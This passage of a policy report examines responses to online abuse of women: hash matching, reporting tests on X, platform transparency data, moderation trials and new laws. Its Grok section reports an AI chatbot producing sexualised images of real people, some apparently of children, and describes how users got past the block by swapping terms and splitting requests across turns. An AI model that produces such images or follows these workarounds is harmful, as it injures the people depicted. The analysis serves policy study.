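StopNCII protects victims' privacy by never seeing their pictures, so it can't check what people register. Someone could register a politician's campaign poster in the hope that platforms would delete it. A rival could register the photos that a sex worker sells.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) addresses this by calling for more caution with unverified hashes. A hash is "verified" if somebody had established that it came from intimate image abuse when it entered the database. The first time an upload matches an unverified hash, the platform should review the upload rather than remove it automatically. This review should prevent the campaign poster from being removed. After that, the platform may remove further matches automatically if it has enough confidence in its system. If it changes the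 permitted distance, the next match counts as a first match again.

A platform that finds a wrong entry in the database should try to have it removed. But a reviewer who sees a harmless picture can't assume that the entry is wrong, because a harmless picture can match the hash of a real nude when the permitted distance between hashes is 30. Ofcom therefore lets platforms infer from a matched picture that an entry is wrong only if they reasonably believe the two hashes are identical. Platforms should also review the balance between precision and recall at least every six months and keep a written record of how they chose it.

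People don't have to check every match. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review where a platform uses unverified hashes or allows larger distances between matching hashes, and less where the system is reliable and a delay would prolong the harm. It also recommends that platforms consider how a wrong removal could harm the person who posted the image, including through lost income. Platforms should also review images the system missed, such as those users reported, because checking only matches can't reveal low recall.

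These checks work much better for the poster than for the sex worker. A reviewer can see that the poster isn't intimate, but the sex worker's photos are, and the reviewer can't see whether she consented to sharing them. If the platform believes the false entry, she loses pictures she chose to publish and would have to appeal and show that they are hers. StopNCII's design makes this hard to avoid, because stricter proof of identity would also deter victims, many of whom would not want to give their names.

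### A test of X's reporting forms

Registering an image doesn't remove copies that are already online, so StopNCII tells victims to report those to the platform first. Li and colleagues tested what happens when such images are reported on X. They used AI to make nude images of five women who don't exist, and ran the faces through facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure they didn't resemble anyone real. They then posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

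The researchers then posed as the women and reported the posts. For five of the accounts, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity, writing that the picture showed them and that they did not consent to it. For the other five, they filed copyright complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that requires platforms to act promptly on valid notices.

| | Copyright complaint | Report of non-consensual nudity |
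|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | – |
| Accounts that X suspended temporarily | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Both groups contained the same five pictures, so differences between the images cannot explain the result. X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, which suggests that it made about five decisions rather than 25. Even so, five out of five compared with none is a very large difference.

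The legal duty is the most likely reason, though the experiment can't isolate its effect. The two forms ask for different information, and the copyright complaints were longer because X had asked for more detail when the researchers tried a short one. The posts also averaged only eight views, and X might have acted faster on a nudity report about a picture that thousands of people had seen. The study covered one platform in 2024, and all five women were young and white.

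Although the copyright complaints worked, they aren't a good substitute for the nudity form. Copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman can file a complaint about a selfie but usually not about a picture her boyfriend took. X also forwards the complaint, including the complainant's full name and street address, to the person who posted the image, which could endanger a woman hiding from a violent former partner.

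In pretests, Li and colleagues also found that reporting one copy of an image did not lead X to remove a second copy, even when the same account had posted both. X was evidently not using those reports to find duplicates, so a victim would have had to find and report every copy herself.

US law has since given reports of intimate images legal force too, requiring platforms to remove the images within 48 hours. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms for reporting routes in the week before the deadline took effect in May 2026. It found one on all but Apple's App Store, and X had added an option that names the new law. This is progress, but X already had a form in 2024, and Indicator didn't submit any images, so its check can't show whether platforms now remove them. Li, interviewed by Hindi (2026) for *What does it take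 to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, expects the legal pressure to work on platforms but notes that survivors must still search for the images, document them and report them again on each new website.

### The Grok case

Until recently, a person who wanted to make and spread a fake nude had to find a tool, give it a photo, generate the image in private and then post it. Fontana and colleagues describe how Grok reduced these steps to one. The victim's photo was often already on X, and when a user replied to it with a request, Grok posted the result publicly in the same conversation.

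xAI, the company that makes Grok, introduced image editing in December 2025. Two organisations estimated how many sexualised images followed. The New York Times (2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million, or at least 41% of the images Grok posted in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, had an AI-assisted system examine 20,000 of Grok's images and classed 12,995 as sexualised. Scaling this up to all 4.6 million images gave about three million, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

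These counts are based on what the pictures show, not on whether the people in them consented. The center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and some people were willing participants. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Three million is therefore too high as an estimate of non-consensual images, but nobody knows by how much.

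X restricted image generation and editing in the second week of January, and on 14 January it announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block applied to all users, including paying ones, Bloomberg Law reported in *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Only paying subscribers could now create images through Grok's account on X, a limit meant to deter anonymous misuse. X also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal, according to the Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

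TechSpot (2026) almost immediately relayed reports that people could easily get round the block. Fontana and colleagues provide better evidence from about two million public conversations with Grok, which they collected between 19 February and 27 March by visiting its page of replies at random times. They examined the 50,041 conversations with a Grok-generated image they could still retrieve. A language model flagged 2,643 of these as containing intimate images of real people made on request. A human annotator checked all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. The images appeared throughout the five weeks.

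The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show how much the block reduced the abuse. The center counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations with missing pictures, some of which X may have deleted for being abusive. Still, these differences don't easily explain so large a fall, so the restrictions probably helped a good deal.

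The requests that succeeded suggest why the block was incomplete. One conversation could contain several kinds:

| What the user asked Grok to do | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| Make clothing more revealing | 60.4% |
| Change to a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit | 54.1% |
| Remove clothing or increase nudity | 42.2% |
| Swap in a particular costume, often from a second picture | 28.4% |
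| Change the pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| Make the fabric sheer or change the material | 14.7% |
| Change to a bikini or other swimwear | 5.2% |

Bikinis, the example X gave when it announced the block on editing, rank near the bottom. This would be expected if the safeguard detected the word "bikini" better than it detected the user's intent, but there is no breakdown from before the block to compare with. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents by Lefkowitz, who found that users replaced the terms the safeguards caught with other terms. Many of the edits look innocent on their own. A request to open two buttons or turn the subject round becomes a problem only in combination with the photo and the earlier requests, so a filter has to check the whole conversation.

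Restricting Grok to paying subscribers did not stop the abuse either. Only 839 users produced the 1,526 conversations, and nine of them produced a fifth. X could have prevented a noticeable share of the abuse by suspending those nine accounts, although their owners could have opened new ones.

About 81% of the people in the images were women or looked feminine. The study's model classed nearly a quarter of the people as private individuals, but it assigned the right role only 52% of the time, so that share is a rough guess.

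X also failed to remove some of the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open the image. The difficulty of judging consent can't excuse the delay, because consent is irrelevant to sexualised images of children and the rules on them are the clearest.

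### Where fakes can be stopped

Grok was unusual because one owner controlled both the tool and the platform. Most fakes pass through several companies' services, and each company can stop some of them.

| Where | What the company can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | Refuse to make the image | Models that people have already downloaded |
| App store | Reject nudification apps | Tools that run on websites |
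| Search engine | Hide the tools and the images | Links that people send each other |
| Host or domain registrar | Take a whole website offline | The same site at a new address |
| Platform | Match known images, remove posts, suspend accounts | New fakes, encrypted chats, other sites |

Of these measures, only refusal by the model can prevent the image from being made. It also protects women who would never have learned that someone had asked for one. A company that runs its own model can change what the model refuses overnight, as xAI did in January, but no one can do that for a model on a user's own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times. Of the more than 2,000 analysed in detail, 96% targeted women, some of them Instagram users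 with few followers. Most were on one website, Civitai, whose rules ostensibly prohibited such intimate images. Stricter enforcement there would make new models harder to find, but wouldn't remove the copies users had already downloaded.

The tools' own websites are another target. In May 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 of them to comply with the law on removing intimate images, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). That law requires a site to take down images that victims report, so it seems poorly suited to tools whose customers receive the picture and then post it elsewhere.

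There is little evidence on how much app stores could achieve. Shultz and colleagues, who audited fake images of European politicians, want app stores, payment companies, hosts and registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve. Payment companies may be the most promising of these, because nudification tools are businesses, and a new web address doesn't help a business that can't take payments. No trial has measured the effect of this proposal.

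Search engines can act on more sites than any single host can, including sites whose owners ignore complaints. According to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*, Google has agreed to use StopNCII's hashes. This should help with known images, but Google has been slower to act on whole websites. Shultz and colleagues found 47 search results for one fake-pornography site, CFAKE, more than a month after the authorities had seized it. Nearly four months after the seizure, searches for ten members of the European Parliament still produced results from the site. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines automatically drop every result for a seized site, so that women don't have to request removal one address at a time. Because the authorities have already decided that the site should be shut down, this carries much less risk to legitimate speech than asking a search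 engine to judge individual pictures.

Closing a site removes everything on it at once, but its users may regroup. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums where people make sexual deepfakes. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary of the study, a new US law did not suppress activity on those forums.

Platforms come last in this chain, after the image has been made and possibly after the victim has seen it. But a fake is most likely to reach her colleagues and family on these platforms, so removing it quickly there limits the harm even if a copy survives on an obscure forum. If a platform also adds each confirmed fake to a shared hash list, the victim doesn't have to report the same picture to every other participating company.

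## Company records, rule changes and field experiments

Outsiders can test a classifier on labelled posts, but only the platform knows how many real posts it removes and how often it is wrong. Companies publish part of this data. Researchers have also compared platforms before and after a change of rules or owner, and a few have run randomised trials on live platforms. Very little of this evidence includes separate results for women.

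### What Meta's figures leave out

For bullying and harassment, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives five figures:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Posts that Meta removed or otherwise acted on | Abuse that stays up |
| Proactive rate | Share of those posts that Meta found before a user reported them | Abuse that nobody found |
| Prevalence | Estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the rule | Who receives the abuse, and cases that need context |
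| Appealed content | Actions that users challenged | People who didn't bother to appeal |
| Restored content | Posts that Meta put back | Mistakes that nobody noticed |

The proactive rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose women on a platform receive 1,000 abusive posts, and the platform removes 95 after its own scans and 5 after users' reports. Its proactive rate is 95%, although the platform missed 900 of the posts. If the women stopped reporting abuse, the rate would rise to 100%.

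Prevalence comes closest to what users see, because Meta estimates it from a sample of views. A prevalence of 0.07% means that seven of every 10,000 views are of content that breaks the rule. For bullying, Meta counts only cases that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of context or meaning, which excludes much covert abuse. An average over all views also hides pile-ons, because even 2,000 abusive replies to one woman would not noticeably change a percentage based on billions of views.

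Meta's figures on appeals cover only content that Meta acted on, so they include people who lost a post but not women whose reports Meta rejected. The European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, states in *Tackling cyber violence against women and girls* that platforms have no data on cyber violence broken down by sex. Without such data, nobody can tell whether enforcement works better for men than for women.

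In 2025 Meta also began to publish the precision of its enforcement, judged by its own rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. That is only slightly better than the one mistaken removal in ten reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Both averages cover many rules, so precision could be much lower on the posts that are hardest for classifiers, such as a post in which a woman copies a threat she received.

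Meta also reported that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)). That spared many people a wrongful removal, but a platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing less content. If it goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 250 removals with 25, it has cut its mistakes by 75%, but its precision is still 90%. This probably explains some of Meta's improvement, because Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that the company was taking down less content overall.

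Independent out-of-court dispute bodies in the EU overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. That is far higher than Meta's figure of about 9% on Facebook, but both can be right because the bodies reviewed only a little over 1,800 cases, and people with a strong case are more likely to file a dispute.

### The EU's database of decisions

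Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must explain why and send a copy of the explanation to a public database (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The copies do not include the content itself. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight large platforms' own reports with all 630 million decisions they filed for the second half of 2025.

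The first two columns below count decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, so the two columns should match. The last two give the companies' own estimates of how well their automated systems perform. YouTube's figures exclude advertisements.

| | In the EU database (millions) | In the company's report (millions) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 | 172 | 96% | 52% |
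| Instagram | 53 | 56 | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 169 | 259 | 98% | 94% |
| Pinterest | 169 | 184 | 96% | 93% |
| YouTube | 0.2 | 30 | 86% | 0.15% |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 20 | 94% | 95% |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 | 4 | 98% | 87% |
| X | None | 21 | 99.8% | 99% |

X filed only about 220,000 decisions of any kind, all of them about illegal content. It reported that almost all of them concerned synthetic media and were made by people, without automation, on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn filed less than 5% of the decisions they reported elsewhere. A ranking of platforms by their entries in the database would therefore mostly reflect differences in how they report decisions.

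Meta estimates that Facebook's automated systems find only about half of the content that breaks its rules. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, which is possible because violations are so rare. If ten posts in 10,000 break the rules and a system misses five of them, it still classifies 99.95% of posts correctly. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15%, which would mean that its system misses almost all violations, so it probably calculated the figure differently. Companies are supposed to give these estimates for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would help to show where women get the least protection, but only Facebook and Instagram did so.

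The database has a category for "Cyber violence against women". A platform must choose one main category for each decision, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* also lists optional keywords, including cyber stalking against women, gendered disinformation and deepfakes that target women. In principle, researchers could use these entries to track how each company handles online gender-based violence.

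The database's category for cyber violence against women fits platforms' rules badly. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, used a language model to match passages from the rules of 31 large services to the database's categories. Only 19 of the 6,225 matches were to this category, and 18 of those passages also matched the general category of cyber violence. Platforms write their rules in gender-neutral language, so a ban on sharing intimate images without consent applies whoever is in the picture.

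One of the researchers checked a sample of the language model's output and found many errors, so the numbers are rough. But the list of categories alone shows the problem. A platform that removes a threat to a woman could file it under cyber violence against women, cyber violence, or "other violation" of its terms, and all three would be accurate. To choose the first, it would have to establish that the target was a woman, which its own rule doesn't require. So a small number of entries in that category wouldn't mean the platform had removed little abuse of women.

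### Meta's changes of January 2025

When Meta narrowed its automatic filters in January 2025, it also loosened its rules on hate. Among other changes, it dropped a ban on describing women as household objects or property. Meta's prevalence figures exclude content that no longer breaks a rule, so its figures for hate before and after that month don't measure the same thing.

The rules on bullying offer a somewhat better comparison. Bullying's prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and Meta blamed a spike in sharing in March, according to Briefly's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down*. Because Meta gives ranges, the true rise could be anywhere from close to zero to a third. Violent and graphic content rose more clearly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes, the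 trade-off Zuckerberg had predicted.

The measured prevalence of bullying on Facebook also rose in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta attributed most of the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affected how they labelled the samples. The company has since begun to use AI to measure prevalence, and the results will appear in its next reports (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)). That could shift the figures again even if users' behaviour stays the same. These changes make the series a poor guide to the new policy's effects.

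The Center for Countering Digital Hate instead counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives these totals:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 |
| Targeted hate, including sexist slurs | 6,900 | More than 30,000 |
| Bullying and personal harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 |

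The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that gendered abuse was among the kinds of abuse that increased on Facebook. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025.

Both could be right, because thirty thousand comments are too few to visibly change a percentage of all views on Facebook, even though they make a large difference to the politicians who receive them. However, the totals alone can't establish that Meta's policy caused the increase. A new president took office in the same month, and totals rise whenever more people comment on politics. Comments posted before the change also had more time to disappear. Measuring abuse as a share of all comments on the same lawmakers, and comparing the trend with that on another platform, would deal with most of these doubts.

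### X after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022, and most of the remaining staff left within a month. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) followed 195 users who had posted hateful tweets that October or November. The share of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale. The method could exaggerate the jump, because a user selected for a hateful tweet in November will tend to show more hate speech in November than in October.

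In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to June 2023. At random times of day, they collected English posts containing listed slurs, then used Perspective to remove posts that were not toxic or were sexually explicit. In a check of 100 remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful. The false positives were typically counterspeech, reclaimed slurs or pornography.

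| | Change in the weekly average after the sale |
|---|---|
| All hate posts | +50% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | +260% |
| Posts with a racist slur | +42% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | +30% |
| Likes on hate posts | +70% |
| Ordinary English posts | +8% |

Hate posts grew much faster than ordinary ones, so their share of all posts rose by nearly 40%. The increase in likes also casts doubt on Musk's statement that people were seeing less hate, though likes measure views only indirectly.

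The rise in hate speech is hard to attribute to particular decisions at X. It was already under way just before the sale, perhaps because users expected looser rules. Outside events also contributed, and the largest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of a beer brand that had featured a transgender woman in an advertisement. Excluding that week, the increase was 44%. The study didn't compare X with another platform, and Hickey and colleagues don't claim that the new ownership caused the rise.

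The study also does not show whether abuse of women increased, because the sample contained too few misogynistic slurs to compare. Even with enough slurs, a list of them would have missed covert abuse.

### Reddit's bans and the incels who left

Reddit has banned whole communities as well as individual posts and users. In 2015 it closed five communities for harassment. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier research which found that former members who stayed on Reddit used far less hate speech after the closures. That result doesn't cover people who moved elsewhere, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that set up their own websites, one of which was r/incels.

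They compared r/incels in the 120 days before its ban in November 2017 with its replacement, incels.co, in the 120 days after:

| | On Reddit, before | On incels.co, after |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 358,053 | 410,903 |
| Average per person | 20 | 181 |

The study's main result is an estimated 73% drop in posting around the time of the ban, relative to the trend before it. Over the full 120 days, however, the much smaller group on the new website wrote slightly more than the whole community had written on Reddit.

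The people who moved after the ban seem to have been the most committed members, and they don't seem to have become more active individually. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 286 people who had used the same name on both sites. These people had been very active on Reddit, and typically posted about 30% less after the move. Many others probably chose new names, so this group may not be representative.

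The clearest benefit was that far fewer newcomers joined. Bertani and colleagues found that active members of r/incels became more toxic after joining, even in parts of Reddit devoted to work or entertainment. If joining caused this change, a ban that keeps newcomers out could prevent more harm than one that only moves existing members elsewhere. But joining may not have been the cause, since men who were already growing more hostile might have been more likely to join. Some former members may also have moved to other Reddit communities, which this comparison would not capture.

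By Perspective's scores, the language on incels.co was no more toxic than it had been on Reddit, but Perspective may miss some of the contempt in incel slang, such as "foid" for a woman. In the other community, the pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald, toxicity rose after the move. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) reports that after banned communities regrouped on other websites, antisocial behaviour spilled back from those sites to the platform that had banned them.

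Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured what incels wrote to each other, not what they sent to women. A forum's size doesn't show whether its members are harassing women more or less on other platforms, such as Instagram.

### Prompts and counterspeech

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems because they assign the intervention at random, so news events and changes of staff affect the treatment and control groups equally.

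Prompts add a step before a post appears. In a large trial on Twitter, Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico (2022) asked a random group of users to reconsider replies that a classifier had scored as offensive. Those users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Some revised or deleted the reply, and the prompted group also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) recount a trial on Nextdoor, an American social network for neighbours. Showing a single screen of guidelines to people joining a community reduced the number of comments that others reported.

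A 6% reduction is small, but prompts don't remove any posts. If the classifier wrongly flags a post, the author loses only a few seconds, so a platform can set a much lower threshold for prompts than for removals. Prompts are unlikely to stop a man who wants to frighten someone, because he can read the prompt and still press send.

Counterspeech has produced less consistent results. Dominik Hangartner and colleagues (2021) sent replies to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Appeals to empathy reduced these users' xenophobic posting over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect. Humour and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect. In a later trial with 2,664 users, Dominik Bär, Abdurahman Maarouf and Stefan Feuerriegel (2024) found instead that a standard warning about consequences reduced hate speech, while replies that a language model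 had tailored to each post did not reduce it and may have increased it.

These trials suggest that some replies can change some people's behaviour, but they do not show which message a women's organisation should use. The sender may matter as much as the wording. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports that messages from well-known people reduced hate. A woman who answers her own abuser has less standing with him than a celebrity does, and her reply could attract more abuse.

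### Hiding offensive posts

Platforms often hide or demote posts that are offensive but don't clearly break a rule. Grüning and Katsaros tested this in two trials on Nextdoor, where members join with their real names and home addresses. In each trial, Nextdoor hid offensive content from 50,000 people and left it visible to another 50,000.

| | First trial (2022) | Second trial (2023–2024) |
|---|---|---|
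| What Nextdoor hid | Comments that a user had reported and a model predicted moderators would remove | Posts and comments that Perspective scored at 0.70 or above |
| When it acted | After a report | Almost as soon as the post appeared |
| Views of offensive posts | Not part of the filter | Down 95% |
| Views of offensive comments | Down 12% | Down about 70% |
| Visits, posting and offensive posting | No detectable change | No detectable change |

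Timing largely explains the difference between 12% and 95%. In the first trial, many people had already read a comment by the time somebody reported it. Platforms that wait for reports before acting on lesser violations, as Meta now does, risk the same problem.

Hiding posts clearly reduced their reach, but Grüning and Katsaros found no sign that people then visited more, wrote more or behaved better. One likely reason is that most users rarely saw offensive posts anyway. In the second trial, only about one in 1,700 posts that the control group viewed was offensive by the study's measure. People whose posts were hidden also received no notice, so they had no reason to change.

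A study on Facebook fits that second explanation. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West (2023) compared comments that scored just above and just below the thresholds for automatic action. When Facebook removed a comment and notified the commenter, that person was less likely to post similar comments later. When Facebook only hid the comment, the person's later behavior didn't change significantly. Removal and notice came together, so the study doesn't show which of the two mattered.

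The Nextdoor trials show that a platform can hide most offensive posts without a noticeable loss of activity, which weakens the commercial argument against doing so. They don't prove that hiding has no effect on behaviour. Few members write offensive comments, so the margin of error is wide even with 100,000 people. Judging by the published averages, the first trial could easily have missed a 20% fall in offensive comments, or a 5% rise in comments of all kinds. It could not have detected an effect as small as the 6% that the Twitter prompts achieved.

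### Effects on women

None of these trials measured how much abuse women received, or whether women posted more as a result. Grüning and Katsaros looked separately at people who visited often, who posted, and who had seen offensive comments before, but didn't compare women with men. Their averages are also a poor guide to what happens to someone in a pile-on. If half the replies to a politician are abusive, hiding the abuse changes her experience of the platform far more than it does for a neighbour who sees one rude post in 1,700.

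The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, lists reduced visibility among the possible measures against content that promotes extreme misogyny or gender-based violence. The board doesn't endorse any measure as best practice (Jóźwiak and Ohnesorge, 2026, *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence*).

In surveys, many women say that abuse has led them to censor themselves. A platform could test whether hiding abuse reverses this by inviting women journalists to take part, hiding flagged replies from a random half of them, and comparing how often the two groups post over the next six months. The hidden replies would have to go into a folder that each woman, or a colleague she trusts, can check. Otherwise, a journalist might not find out that one of the replies contains her address.

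## What laws require and how they are enforced

Diallo (2025), in *Tracking Countries' Efforts on Technology-Facilitated Violence against Women and Girls*, reviewed more than 200 measures against online gender-based violence that countries had reported to the UN by June 2024. New or amended laws were the most common kind, at 27%. Most of the laws given as examples punish individual abusers, though a 2019 regulation in Indonesia also lets victims ask platforms to remove content. Very few countries reported a dedicated budget.

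Since then, several governments have placed duties on companies as well. The strictest deadlines apply to intimate images, while platforms have much more discretion under the rules on threats, insults and pile-ons.

| Law | Applies from | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 May 2025 for individuals, 19 May 2026 for platforms | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | $53,088 per violation for platforms; two years in prison for publishing images of adults |
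| UK: Online Safety Act 2023 | 17 March 2025 for illegal content | Assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| UK: Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Became law on 29 April 2026; Ofcom is consulting on the removal duty | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | 10% of worldwide revenue; prosecution for defying an Ofcom decision |
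| Brazil: Decree 12,976 | July 2026 | Remove reported intimate images within two hours; act on coordinated harassment | Enforcement lies with the data protection authority |
| EU: Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large platforms, February 2024 for others | Handle notices promptly; very large platforms must also assess and reduce risks | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU: ban on nudification tools | 2 December 2026 | Keep AI systems that make intimate images without consent off the market | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
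| EU: Directive 2024/1385 | National laws due by 14 June 2027 | Countries must criminalise a list of online offences | For sharing intimate images, countries must allow at least one year in prison |

### Removal after a report

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms in the US 48 hours from a valid request to remove a non-consensual intimate image, whether genuine or AI-made. When it began enforcing the rule, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) explained that platforms must also remove any identical copies they know about. A victim must sign her request, identify the image, state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The National Law Review lists most of these requirements.

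A victim doesn't have to own the copyright to use the procedure, so she can use it for a picture her boyfriend took. This removes a major weakness of the copyright complaints that succeeded in Li and colleagues' test on X. However, the rule on copies covers only identical files, so if her former boyfriend crops the photo and posts it again, she may have to send another request.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes removal the safer choice for a platform. According to Mondaq, a platform that takes an image down in good faith is protected from liability even if the image turns out not to qualify for removal. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a fine. Unlike US copyright law, the Act has no procedure for the person who posted the material to send a counter-notice to have it restored.

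Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 sets the same deadline. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that the duty also covers search engines, which have 48 hours to stop people from finding a reported image. Ministers can designate "trusted flaggers", organisations that report images and help companies decide whether the images qualify. Ferguson's *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (2026) reports that, as of 25 November 2026, Ofcom was consulting on the removal duty.

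The British government has a more ambitious aim: victims should have to report an image only once. In a February 2026 announcement, *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours*, ministers said that platforms would then delete the image everywhere and block each new upload. The Act lets ministers set up a register of intimate images, require companies to block whatever is on it, and introduce penalties of up to £3 million, but it doesn't achieve the government's aim by itself. The register would have the same technical limits as StopNCII's list.

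Brazil gives platforms only two hours to remove an image. A platform must also mark the image so that nobody can upload it to the same service again, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. In Li and colleagues' test, X took between 13 and 25 hours to act on the copyright complaints. At that speed, a platform would easily meet the American deadline but miss the Brazilian one. To meet Brazil's deadline, it would need reviewers on duty day and night or a system that removes images automatically.

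None of these deadlines would help Lina, the journalist whose address appeared in a reply. The American and British rules and Brazil's two-hour limit cover only intimate images, although Brazil's decree also requires a prompt response to notices about other violence against women. The EU's Digital Services Act applies to any illegal content, but it requires platforms to decide on notices in a timely, diligent and objective way rather than within a set number of hours.

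### Finding abuse without a report

When companies have a duty to look for abuse, victims have to do less of the searching themselves. In Britain, this duty comes from the Online Safety Act, which requires companies to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering certain illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. A company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice is treated as having met the duty, while one that chooses another method must be able to show that it works.

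In May 2026, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) added hash matching to the codes for certain services, ahead of other safety measures it had consulted on at the same time. Ofcom wants companies to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. This duty is easier to enforce than a general duty to find misogyny would be, partly because a company doesn't have to interpret what it finds.

Brazil's decree requires platforms to act on coordinated harassment, a duty that is much harder to carry out. They must look for signs of a campaign and take proportionate steps to reduce the reach of the harmful posts, even if the woman targeted hasn't complained. The decree places particular emphasis on women with a public profile, such as journalists and politicians.

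This addresses a gap in post-by-post screening. A platform would have to look for patterns, such as 300 accounts that have never written to a journalist all replying to her within an hour. But the same pattern appears when a minister announces an unpopular decision and people respond angrily, so the platform has to judge the content as well as the timing. Each post will often be lawful on its own.

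According to Inside Privacy, a single failure is unlikely to make a company liable. Regulators are supposed to examine whether a platform's systems as a whole are adequate, so it could miss one pile-on and still comply. That gives companies less reason to suppress every burst of criticism, but it also means the decree offers little to a woman whose case the platform missed.

### Assessing risks and changing the design

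The Digital Services Act takes this systemic approach further. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create. They must also do this before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act lists gender-based violence among the risks to consider. Companies must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find, such as changing their recommendation systems, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission supervises the process.

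For example, a platform planning to let users edit photographs with a chatbot should ask beforehand how people might use it to undress women. If it launched the tool without adequate precautions, the Commission could act against the company without proving that any particular image was illegal. However, the duty doesn't apply to the small websites that host much of this abuse, because they have far fewer than 45 million users.

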